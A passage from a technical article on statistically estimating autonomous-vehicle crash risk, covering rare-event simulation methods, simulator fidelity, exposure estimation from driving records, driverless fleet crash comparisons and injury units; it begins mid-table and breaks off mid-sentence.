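|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap | 1% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Longer gap | 99% | 50% | 1.98 |

The 5,000 short-gap tests produce about 100 collisions. Each counts for 0.02, so the estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0002. Its standard error is close to 10%, compared with 71% for plain sampling, because the estimate is based on about 100 collisions instead of two.

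The weight of 1.98 makes the estimate sensitive to a single collision. A collision in one of the 5,000 longer-gap crossings would add 0.000198 to the estimate, nearly doubling it. That collision may be the only sign of a large part of the risk, even though the team might be tempted to discard it as a fluke.

A worse case is that the longer gaps are dangerous but the tests happen not to show it. Suppose longer-gap crossings end in a collision with probability 0.0001. The true violation probability for class C is then about 0.0003, but the 5,000 longer-gap tests have a 61% chance of producing no collisions. If they produce none, the team would report about 0.0002 with a standard error of 10%, even though the estimate is a third too low. By the rule of three, 5,000 passes show only that the longer-gap probability is below 0.0006, so a cautious upper bound for the whole class would be at least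 0.0008.

The weights also depend on the assumption that short gaps make up 1% of night crossings. If the share is actually 2%, the true violation probability is twice the estimate, and the error would not show up in the test results.

### Methods that learn where to sample

In this example, the engineers knew in advance that short gaps were dangerous. With a DNN, they often don't know where the failures are, so they use adaptive methods that learn a good $q$ from the tests.

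In theory there is a perfect $q$: draw only scenarios that end in a violation, in proportion to how often they occur on the road. Every test would then have the weight $p$, and a single test would give the exact answer. As O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, point out, nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing $p$. They approximated it with the cross-entropy method:

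1. Run a batch of random scenarios and record the shortest time to collision in each.
2. Pick out the most dangerous 1% of the batch.
3. Shift the sampling distribution towards scenarios like these, giving more weight to those that are likely in normal traffic.
4. Repeat with the new distribution for a set number of rounds, then draw a final sample from the best distribution and compute the weighted estimate.

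O'Kelly and colleagues simulated about two kilometres of a Californian motorway with five surrounding vehicles, each driven by neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic. They tested two driving policies, one that relied mainly on a laser scanner and an end-to-end DNN that used both rendered camera images and laser data.

For the end-to-end DNN, the learned distribution produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. When a dangerous event was defined as a time to collision of 0.22 seconds or less, 50,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of 59 events per million, with a standard error of 18. The same number of plain runs gave an estimate of 113 per million, with a standard error of 46. At the mildest threshold, 0.25 seconds, plain sampling was slightly more precise.

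These comparisons leave out the runs that the method needed to learn its distribution. For the laser-based policy, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, and the final 100,000 runs gave a standard error of about 45% at the rarest threshold. If plain sampling had used all 600,000 runs, its standard error would have been about 37%. For the end-to-end DNN, learning took only 20,000 runs, so even counting those, the method had a lower standard error than plain sampling for the rarest events.

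The cross-entropy method needs an assumption about the shape of the sampling distribution, which may fit badly if failures occur in several unrelated kinds of scenario. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, avoided this with adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare probability into a chain of common ones:

$$P(f<\gamma) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(f<L_k \mid f<L_{k-1})$$

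Here $f$ is the shortest time to collision in a run, $\gamma$ is the threshold for a failure, and the levels $L_k$ fall step by step from infinity to $\gamma$. The program starts with random scenarios and discards the safest. It replaces them with copies of the others, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats this at a lower level. If each round keeps half of the scenarios, 13 rounds reach events with a probability of about 1 in 8,000.

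Splitting helps most when failures are very rare. If the failure probability falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, plain sampling needs 10,000 times as many runs for the same relative precision. In the ideal case, the relative variance of the splitting estimate only doubles.

Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI. OpenPilot uses DNNs to interpret camera images and conventional software to plan and control the car's movements. They ran it in the CARLA simulator on a highway with five other vehicles, in varying weather, for up to ten seconds per run. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, even if the vehicles didn't touch.

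The estimated failure rate was about 1 in 10,000 runs, or one failure per 1,250 miles. Norden and colleagues checked this estimate against roughly 160,000 plain runs. At that rate, those runs would contain about 16 failures, so the check has a standard error of about 25%.

Splitting alone reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with plain sampling, though plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a neural network to generate scenarios like the failures they had found, and used it for importance sampling. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100, even after they gave plain sampling extra runs to match those used for splitting.

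Several of the crashes happened when direct sunlight or heavy rain degraded the camera images. In one, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception network's output showed high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner was not cautious enough given this uncertainty, and OpenPilot accelerated into the other car. Testing either component separately could have missed this failure. However, most cars with OpenPilot also used radar, which CARLA could not simulate at the time, so the real system might have avoided some of these crashes.

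### Dense reinforcement learning

Both methods choose the settings of a scenario before it starts, but in a longer drive through traffic, a crash may depend on what another driver does at one moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a neural network to control the surrounding cars during the run. These cars mostly behave as if driven by ordinary drivers, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability the network learned.

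The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its manoeuvres. If a driver would cut in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities and the test raises this to once in ten, the cut-in has a weight of 0.001.

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, using rewards. It works poorly here because very little of what happens in a normal drive affects whether there is a crash, so the useful data get lost among the rest. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uncritical moments from the training data and connects the critical ones. Feng and colleagues first tried this on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. The network learned to raise the crash rate with dense learning, which discarded 99.3% of the time steps, but not with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all the data.

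The main task was a simulated 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The tested driving model crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million runs in normal traffic and in 3.2 of every 1,000 runs among the trained cars. The weighted estimate matched the rate in normal traffic. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in normal traffic but an average of 91,000 with the trained cars, about 2,100 times fewer. The same cars also worked for a second driving model without retraining, so one round of training could serve several assessments.

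In one version of the training, the network learned from runs that it had generated itself. It caused more and more crashes, but the weighted crash rate was below the true rate. The network was probably producing some kinds of crash often and others too rarely, which is the same danger as with the longer gaps in class C. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by using a separate, fixed policy to collect the training data.

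This method's neural network drives the surrounding traffic, not the tested vehicle. According to the US National Science Foundation, in *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the work focused mainly on moving objects and road geometry, though researchers could extend it to conditions such as weather. The thousandfold speed-up therefore does not show how quickly the method would find a camera network's failures in glare.

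### The 2026 behavioural safety assessment

Several of the same researchers have since made this kind of sampling part of a proposed independent safety test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the test into two stages. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving-licence exam, with set scenarios such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing. The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic.

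The competency test assumes that a vehicle that passes one case will also pass similar ones, rather than estimating a violation probability. For the cut-in scenario, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. This assumption is risky for a DNN. In the tests by Li and colleagues described earlier, all four end-to-end autopilots failed some easier cases even though they had passed harder ones.

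For the crash-rate test, Liu and colleagues first simulated normal traffic in which drivers occasionally fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle. They adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crashes resembled real crash records. Simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. Because they had tuned the simulation to crash data, this agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

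At each moment, the program calculates a danger score for every nearby vehicle. It multiplies the probability that a driver would make each possible manoeuvre by the probability that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, then adds up the results. It then makes the highest-scoring vehicle more likely to perform dangerous manoeuvres.

The testers have no access to the tested vehicle's internal workings, so they use a model of a human driver in its place to calculate the crash probabilities. If a DNN fails in a situation that a human would handle easily, that situation's score may be close to zero, and the program then won't create extra tests of it. Such failures would still occur at their natural rate, but they would be rare and each would have a large weight, like the longer-gap collision in class C.

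Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both stages to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed six of the 14 competency tests. When pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk, about 79% of cases ended in a collision. Over about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban route, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

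At that rate, a plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so the result doesn't depend much on importance sampling. For a vehicle as safe as a human driver, 100 crashes would take about 33 million miles.

These simulations did not include a perception network, because Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception module and gave the planner the exact positions of all objects. They did the same when Autoware drove a real car on a test track among virtual vehicles. The car had various crashes there too, which they describe as consistent with the simulation, but they do not report a crash rate for the track. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the same track test, so the test provides little evidence about the software available in late 2026.

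The DNN-based system in the assessment was Tesla's Full Self-Driving, version 12.5.5, which drove a real car using its own sensors. It passed all ten cases Liu and colleagues gave it, five with an oncoming dummy car turning left and five with a dummy child crossing the road. The exact form of the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure probability at 26%, and this bound applies only to the mix of cases the researchers chose.

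### Sampling error and simulator bias

All the simulation methods above estimate the violation probability in the simulator. When Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, they mean that their average estimate matches the result for simulated normal traffic. Norden and colleagues point out that no search method can correct for unrealistic images or drivers. If the simulated violation probability for class C is 0.0002 and the true one is 0.0004, running 100 times as many simulations reduces the standard error from 10% to 1% but leaves the estimate at half the true value.

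Zhao and colleagues propose a measure of this problem called Risk Estimation Fidelity. Let $\hat\theta^s$ be the probability of failure estimated from simulated tests and $\hat\theta^r$ the estimate from road tests. The simulator achieves $(\epsilon,\alpha)$-fidelity if

$$P\left(|\hat\theta^s-\hat\theta^r|<\epsilon\right) > 1-\alpha$$

In words, the two estimates should differ by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$, with confidence of at least $1-\alpha$. If $\theta^s$ and $\theta^r$ are the true probabilities in the simulator and on the road, the difference has three parts:

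$$\hat\theta^s-\hat\theta^r = (\hat\theta^s-\theta^s) + (\theta^s-\theta^r) + (\theta^r-\hat\theta^r)$$

The first part is the sampling error of the simulated tests, and the last is the sampling error of the road tests. Engineers can reduce both by running more tests. The middle part is the simulator's bias, which they can reduce only by improving the simulator.

Zhao and colleagues give an invented example that counts near misses as failures. A team records 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 0.034, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, a rate of 0.0225. The difference is 0.0115, with a standard error of 0.0088. The team wants 95% confidence that the difference is within 0.02, but the data support only 83% confidence, so the simulator does not qualify.

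This does not show that the simulator is biased. Even if the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

The team then runs 2,000 more simulated scenarios, for a total of 102 near misses in 4,000, and its confidence rises to 91%. Almost all of this increase occurs because the simulated near-miss rate happens to be higher in the larger sample. If the rate had stayed at 0.0225, doubling the number of simulations would have raised the confidence only from 83% to 84%, because most of the sampling error comes from the 500 road tests. Even unlimited simulation would have raised it only to about 85%.

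After the team improves the simulator, 2,000 new runs produce 58 near misses, and the confidence just exceeds 95%. The team then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a near-miss rate of 0.0283, with a 95% interval from 0.0269 to 0.0298. That interval covers only the simulator's sampling error. With a tolerance of 0.02, the road estimate could still be between about 0.008 and 0.048.

### From near misses to crashes

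A simulator that is accurate on near misses may not be accurate on crashes. A tolerance of 0.02 is 100 times class C's violation probability, so a simulator that never produced a collision would be well within that tolerance. Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more in practice than absolute error.

A tighter tolerance does not help when the road sample is small. If the collision probability is 0.0002, there is a 90% chance that 500 road crossings will contain no collisions. A simulator that never produces collisions would then match the road data perfectly. The usual formula would give a standard error of zero, because the normal approximation behind it is inaccurate when collisions are this rare. By the rule of three, 500 crossings without a collision only put the road probability below 0.006, 30 times the value for class C.

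Near misses and crashes can also have different causes, as in the earlier example of narrow streets, and a simulator may reproduce only some of them. Suppose 100,000 real night crossings produce 3,000 near misses and 20 collisions. Most of the near misses happen because the car brakes a little late, but 16 of the collisions happen because glare hides the pedestrian. A simulator that models braking well but has no glare might also produce about 3,000 near misses, but only four collisions. Its collision probability would then be a fifth of the real one, even though the near-miss rates nearly match.

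A simulator could match the collision rate on real roads and still reproduce the wrong failures. If all its collisions happened on wet roads and all the real ones happened in glare, its estimated rate would be wrong for a drier city, and developers would collect the wrong training data.

Comparing the collision rates directly would take too much driving. Estimating class C's probability on the road with a standard error of 10% requires about 500,000 night crossings, or ten million driving hours. Zhao and colleagues therefore want to combine test results with other evidence, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models, but they leave the statistical method to future work.

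### The gap for camera networks

For a network that drives from camera images, the rendered images are another source of bias. A detector trained on real photographs may miss a simulated pedestrian because the rendering differs from its training images, which would make the simulated risk too high. It may also perform better in simulation than on the road because the simulated lens is always clean, which would make the simulated risk too low. These errors can partly cancel in one class and add up in another.

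Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between simulation and road mainly to limited realism in the simulated sensor data and in the other road users. They bypassed perception when testing Autoware, which removes the first problem from the experiment but also removes the perception failures that the simulator would need to reproduce. As a compromise, their test track can insert virtual vehicles into the images from a real car's camera. The road, light and lens are real, but the vehicle the network must detect is still rendered.

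Zhao and colleagues mention three ways to measure the image gap: comparing individual real and synthetic data points, the statistics of whole datasets, or the system's outputs for real and synthetic inputs. The first two can mislead if they treat all differences alike. A simulated street with the wrong brickwork might differ from the photograph in thousands of pixels without affecting the car, while a small missing reflection on a wet road might hide a pedestrian.

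Comparing outputs is more relevant to a risk estimate. Suppose engineers rebuild 1,000 recorded night crossings in a simulator and run the same detector on both versions. The detector misses the pedestrian for dangerously long in 10 simulated crossings and 40 real ones. In the earlier example for class C, such misses occurred in 1% of encounters, 1.5% of those misses led to a collision, and other errors added 0.00005 to the violation probability. With a miss rate of 4% instead, the total would be 0.00065, more than three times the simulated value of 0.0002.

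This comparison needs only 1,000 crossings because missed detections are much more common than collisions. But it assumes that 1.5% of misses lead to a collision on the road, as they do in the simulator. If real misses last longer, for instance because glare persists as the car approaches, the true violation probability would be even higher.

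## Exposure, and what crashes on public roads can confirm

A simulator can estimate how often a vehicle hits a pedestrian in a night crossing, but not how many night crossings the vehicle will encounter. Engineers have to get that number, the exposure, from records of real driving. Once a fleet is on the road, they can also compare its crashes with the risk estimate, if the crash records contain enough detail.

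### Counting scenarios in recorded driving

De Gelder (2022), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, estimated exposure from 63 hours of driving. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50-kilometre route six times in a car with three radars and a camera. The estimate took three steps:

1. A program tagged what each vehicle was doing, for example "braking", "changing lane" or "leading vehicle", and gave each tag a start and an end time.
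2. It searched for the combinations of tags that define a scenario class. In a cut-in, for instance, a vehicle that is changing lane goes from "no leading vehicle" to "leading vehicle".
3. It counted the matches and divided by the hours of driving.

The program found 1,300 cases of a leading vehicle braking, 297 cut-ins and 291 approaches to a slower vehicle, or 20.6, 4.7 and 4.6 per hour. These figures depend on how the scenarios are defined. For example, a vehicle counted as slower if it drove at no more than 90% of the car's speed, and a stricter limit would have lowered the exposure. The choice of limit doesn't matter if the simulations use the same one. Missed scenarios are a bigger problem, especially if the program tends to miss the cut-ins with the shortest gaps.

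Engineers often assume that the number of encounters per hour follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(n) = \frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the average number of encounters per hour. The formula holds if encounters happen one at a time, at a constant average rate, and if one encounter does not make another more likely. De Gelder tested this assumption and rejected it for all three classes. He suggests that the rate varies with the road, the driver and the time of day.

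The average is still a reasonable estimate of exposure on that route, but when the rate varies, the uncertainty is larger than the Poisson formula would give. Suppose a fleet records 50 night crossings in 1,000 hours. The standard error would be 14% if the crossings were independent, but 32% if they came in groups of five, as they might outside bars at closing time.

Rare classes need far more recording. The vehicle in the worked example meets class D, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van at night, once in 5,000 hours. A 63-hour recording would have a 99% chance of containing no class D encounters, and estimating their frequency with a standard error of 10% would take about 500,000 hours. Multiplying the separate frequencies of parked vans, pedestrians and darkness would require less recording, but the result is accurate only if they are independent. Delivery vans tend to park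 where there are people, so the product would probably be too low.

Engineers also need to know how the attributes vary within a class, because the simulator has to draw its tests from that distribution. De Gelder used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve around each recorded scenario and averages the curves:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{N h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

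The $x_i$ are the $N$ recorded scenarios, each with $d$ attributes. $K$ is the bell curve, and $h$ is its width, chosen to best predict each scenario from the others. To create a test, the program picks a recorded scenario at random and shifts its values slightly.

This works well for ordinary cut-ins, but crashes come from unusual ones. De Gelder simulated an adaptive cruise control with a human driver as backup, and about 0.2% of cut-ins ended in a crash. At that rate, the 297 recorded cut-ins would produce fewer than one crash on average. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how far the bell curves spread beyond the recorded data.

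### The same network in different use

Exposure depends on where and when people use the vehicle, apart from side effects of the DNN's driving, such as a long following gap that invites cut-ins. Suppose the operator in the worked example extends its service to later hours, and class C encounters double from 50,000 to 100,000 per million driving hours. The expected serious injuries in class C double from 1.5 to 3.0, so the total risk rises from 2.32 to 3.82 even though the DNN has not changed.

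The average collision rate also rises, from about 7 to 11 per million encounters. Anyone who saw only that average might conclude that the vehicle had become worse at driving.

De Gelder's drivers recorded their data by day and in good weather, so engineers cannot use it to estimate exposure to night crossings. He notes that they would need extra arguments before using the data for an ODD with different conditions.

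Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, treats the mix of conditions as another unknown to estimate. He divides the ODD into operating conditions. If $\psi_i$ is the share of miles in condition $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the probability of an accident per mile there, the overall probability per mile is

$$\theta = \sum_i \psi_i\,\theta_i$$

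The shares have a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. It has a parameter $a_i$ for each condition, which becomes $a_i + N_i$ after $N_i$ miles in condition $i$. Each $\theta_i$ has a Beta distribution, which Popov updates with accidents and accident-free miles, just as engineers update the estimate for a scenario class with violations and passes.

Miles change both estimates, while accidents change only the second. Popov illustrates this with five invented conditions and five cars, using accident probabilities far higher than any real car's. One car drives 100 miles without an accident, 45 of them in the most dangerous condition. His parameters give these averages for that car:

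| Evidence | Expected share of miles in the worst condition | Expected accident probability per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Before driving | 10% | 0.0023 |
| After 100 miles, using the car's own records | 27.5% | 0.0030 |
| After 100 miles, using the whole fleet's accident records | 27.5% | 0.0026 |

The car's expected accident probability has risen even though it has had no accidents, because its owner evidently drives in worse conditions than first assumed. A model with a single accident probability would give a lower estimate after the same 100 miles. Accident-free miles from the other cars lower the estimate for each condition, but the car's own miles still determine its mix of conditions.

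Because the two parts are separate, an operator entering a new city could keep the accident probabilities and replace the shares, but only for conditions in which the fleet has already driven. Experience from a mild climate would be of little use for estimating accident probabilities in a polar winter.

Popov also assumes that an accident in one condition provides no information about the others. This is doubtful for a DNN, which might miss pedestrians in fog and in heavy rain for the same reason. He shows that positive dependence between the conditions makes a high overall accident probability more likely, but leaves open how to measure that dependence. He looked for real data to demonstrate the method, but the accident databases he examined in the United States, Britain and Germany lacked the necessary detail.

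### Measuring unsafe scenarios without probabilities

Since exposure data are hard to collect, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, propose a measure that does not need them. They calculate what share of all possible scenarios is dangerous, giving every scenario equal weight instead of using the operational distribution. If $\Omega$ is the scenario space and $\mathcal{D}$ the dangerous part of it, the measure is

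$$\text{dangerous share} = \frac{\text{vol}(\mathcal{D})}{\text{vol}(\Omega)}$$

Zhou and colleagues generate scenarios of one car following another by drawing random gaps from 5 to 100 metres, random speeds up to 40 m/s and random behaviour by the car ahead. They count a scenario as dangerous if the time to collision falls to one second or less. With a published cruise-control model, 17% of the scenarios were dangerous over five seconds. The researchers warn against comparing this figure with a crash rate, since many of the random scenarios are unrealistic or present unavoidable danger.

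The method needs no road data and avoids the problem of rare events. Simulating up to a million scenarios took less than a minute on an ordinary computer. For scenarios short enough to calculate exactly, the simulated share was within about 1% of the exact share.

The drawback is that a dangerous scenario counts the same whether it happens daily or once a century. Zhou and colleagues argue that this hardly matters when comparing two highly automated vehicles. Their proof requires the scenarios that endanger only one of the vehicles to have roughly equal probabilities. They expect this because good vehicles differ mainly in rare borderline cases, but one rare case can be a thousand times more common than another.

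The worked example shows how the ranking could be wrong. Suppose classes C and D have equal volumes in scenario space, and all scenarios within a class are equally likely. Vehicle 1 collides only in 1% of class D, and vehicle 2 only in 0.1% of class C. Vehicle 1 has ten times the dangerous volume of vehicle 2, but it would have two collisions per million hours, compared with 50 for vehicle 2.

Zhou and colleagues also fitted models of the cruise controls in six production cars to field data and ranked them by safety. The car ranked safest had the shortest preferred following gap, 0.47 seconds, or 14 metres at 30 m/s. They attribute its ranking to a strong response to differences in speed. The test may also favour this car because it starts every car at a random gap and lasts only five seconds, whereas on the road this car would spend hours at its short preferred gap.

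### How far mileage goes

Road crashes provide evidence without a simulator or scenario classes, but this evidence accumulates slowly. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive to support a safety claim. Their approach assumes a constant failure rate per mile, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) re-examined it.

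De Gelder quotes US figures for 2018 that imply about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 260 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Zhao, Salako and colleagues use an example target of one fatal event in 10 billion miles, which would require 30 billion miles without one. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reached 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026.

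Evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the test mileage needed. In the method of Zhao, Salako and colleagues, assessors state how confident they are that the vehicle already meets a strict engineering goal, and the calculation uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with that confidence. Suppose the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the assessors want to be 95% sure that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. Their formula then requires about 65 million miles without a death if initial confidence in the goal is 90%, about 260 million if it is 50%, and about 450 million if it is 10%.

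So the saving depends on justifying the 90%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The 90% would be harder to justify for a vehicle whose safety depends entirely on a DNN.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Crashes of any kind are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure their rate sooner. Eric Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, published such a comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. It covers Waymo's driverless operation in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

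Collision Repair Mag gives the totals as 64 police-reportable Waymo crashes in almost 50 million miles and 900,509 human crashes in about 222 billion miles. That is 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) and Smart Cities Dive report the differences for particular kinds of crash:

| Kind of crash | Waymo's rate per mile compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
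| Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Being rear-ended | 40% lower |

If the crash count of 64 follows a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for the overall reduction runs from about 60% to 76%. The figures for particular kinds of crash are less certain, since a kind with only five crashes would have an interval from 1.6 to 11.7 crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one, but over only 555,000 miles. At the average human rate for the four cities, drivers would have about two crashes in that distance, which is too few for the comparison to mean much.

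The IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it used Waymo's mileage figures and the crash descriptions that operators file. No other driverless operator had published enough mileage for a comparison. Earlier studies by Waymo's researchers had found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) describes one of them, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and eleven groups of crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

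### What the reports leave out

A US federal order requires companies to report even minor incidents with automated vehicles. By contrast, half of human drivers' property-damage crashes and a third of their injury crashes go unreported, according to an IIHS estimate cited by CBT News.

To make the crash counts comparable, the IIHS researchers read the operators' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that 22% of 736 crashes would have been reported (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). Jang had a large language model apply a similar rule to a comparable set, and it selected 27%. If the IIHS had used that share, and the additional crashes were spread evenly, Waymo's rate would have been about 1.6 per million miles and the reduction 61% instead of 68%. Including the crashes that human drivers never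 reported would make the reduction larger again.

Towing records can also mislead, because operators often tow a car that cannot resume driving by itself, whatever the damage. In the full set of reports that Jang analysed, only the automated vehicle needed towing in 791 crashes, and only the other party's vehicle in 159. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

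About half of the driverless vehicles in Jang's data had no passengers when they crashed. A crash involving an empty car puts fewer people at risk of injury, so part of the reduction in injury crashes is probably not due to how the cars drive.

A fleet may also drive in easier conditions than the people in the comparison. The IIHS left out motorways because Waymo did not use them during the study period, but routes and hours within a city can differ too. Suppose two fleets have the same violation probabilities as in the worked example, but one meets classes C and D half as often. That fleet would have 12 collisions per million hours instead of 18, although it would be no better at handling any kind of scenario.

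### Why an odds ratio is not a crash probability

Researchers can also compare crashes without knowing the mileage. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), whose work Jang summarises, matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. In most matched scenarios, the automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident. The exceptions were dawn and dusk (odds ratio 5.25) and turning (1.98).

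These numbers are easy to read as "five times as likely to crash at dusk". The invented figures below give the same odds ratio:

| | Crashes at dusk | Million miles at dusk | Crashes at other times | Million miles at other times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Human drivers | 400 | 100 | 8,400 | 2,100 |

The odds that a crash happened at dusk are 20 to 80 for the automated vehicles and 400 to 8,400 for the human drivers, which gives an odds ratio of 5.25. But the automated vehicles have one crash per million miles both at dusk and at other times, and the human drivers have four per million miles in both conditions. The ratio is high only because the automated fleet does 20% of its driving at dusk, while the human drivers do less than 5% of theirs then.

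With a different distribution of miles, the same odds ratio could reflect a real weakness at dusk, and matching the crashes on weather or road type does not establish how many miles were driven at dusk. A high odds ratio is still a good reason to include dusk among the scenario attributes and test it. The same applies to turning, which a city taxi may do more often per mile than a commuter's car.

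Jang's own study is later work on a related question. It compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven vehicles in 2021–2024, covering all US operators that file reports. Under his main definition of driverless operation, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human-driven ones. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56.

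The first result seems to contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding's finding about turning, but the two studies use different vehicles, definitions and comparisons. The result also depends on how well the language model classified the crashes. Jang could not measure the model's accuracy for this type of crash from the operators' structured data, and one of his checks on the result failed when he reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions of the automated ones.

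Jang also used crashes in place of the missing mileage. If a fleet's chance of being hit from behind is proportional to how much it drives, the number of such hits can replace its mileage. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle 0.12 times for every time they were hit (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

The IIHS rates give a similar ratio, 0.15, since Waymo's vehicles hit others at 9% of the human rate and were hit at 60% of it. The two studies share many crashes, so this agreement is only weak confirmation. Waymo's cars were also hit less often per mile than human drivers' cars, so the assumption is not quite right, at least for Waymo, and this method underestimates how much its cars drove.

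### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The most direct test of a scenario-based estimate would be to predict the number of collisions in each class before a vehicle goes into service, then count how many occur. De Gelder, Popov, and Zhou and colleagues do not compare their estimates with later crashes. The IIHS researchers and Jang study real crashes, but they have no earlier predictions for each class to compare them with. De Gelder suggests comparing his predicted injury rate with road statistics. This could reveal that the total is wrong, but it would miss two errors that cancel out.

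In the worked example, a test of 50 million miles at an average of 20 miles per hour would cover 2.5 million hours of driving. The predicted numbers of collisions are 5 in class A, 10 in B, 25 in C and 5 in D. If the prediction for class C is correct, the count should fall between 16 and 35 about 95% of the time. If the true violation probability were twice as high, the chance of 35 or fewer collisions would be about 2%. In class D, a correct prediction would usually give between 1 and 10 collisions, but a vehicle twice as dangerous would also stay in that range more than half the time.

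To explain a mismatch, the operator would also have to log every encounter in each class, including those that ended safely. Otherwise, 50 collisions in class C could mean either that the violation probability was twice as high as predicted or that pedestrians crossed twice as often as predicted.

Like simulated tests, this test requires the driving system to stay the same. Zhao, Salako and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation if separate safety subsystems keep the overall rate steady while the learned parts change, but not after a thorough retraining. If an operator released a thoroughly retrained network every three months, 50 million miles over four years would be divided among 16 versions. Each version would be expected to have only one or two class C collisions, so the operator could test the average across versions but not the version currently on the road.

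## Loss, and how it combines with probability into risk

The worked example used losses of 0.01 to 0.2 serious injuries per collision. For a real vehicle, engineers have to choose a unit of harm, then work out how much of it a typical collision in each class causes.

### Units of harm

Doctors grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal), and classify a casualty by the highest grade. De Gelder and colleagues count everyone with a grade of 2 (moderate) or higher. A low cut-off gives researchers more cases, but it counts a broken wrist and a death equally. Counting only deaths avoids this, but deaths are so rare that the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the few fastest crashes.

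Injuries and property damage can be added together if both are valued in money. Suppose an operator values a serious injury at €500,000 and the repairs after each collision at €10,000. Class C of the worked example then costs €850,000 per million driving hours. Classes B and D tied at 0.4 serious injuries, but B now costs €240,000 and D costs €220,000, because B has twice as many collisions.

### From impact speed to injury

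An injury risk function gives the probability of an injury from a few facts about the crash. Researchers usually fit it to crash records by logistic regression. The most common input is the sudden change in a person's speed, written $\Delta v$. If two cars of equal mass collide and stay together, each changes speed by half the impact speed. In the same kind of collision between a 1,500 kg car and a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 95% of the impact speed and the car's by only 5%. Pedestrians also have no seat belt or bodywork to protect them, so engineers need a separate function for each type of road user.

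For car occupants in rear-end crashes, de Gelder and colleagues use a function that Kusano and Gabler fitted to 1,406 crashes:

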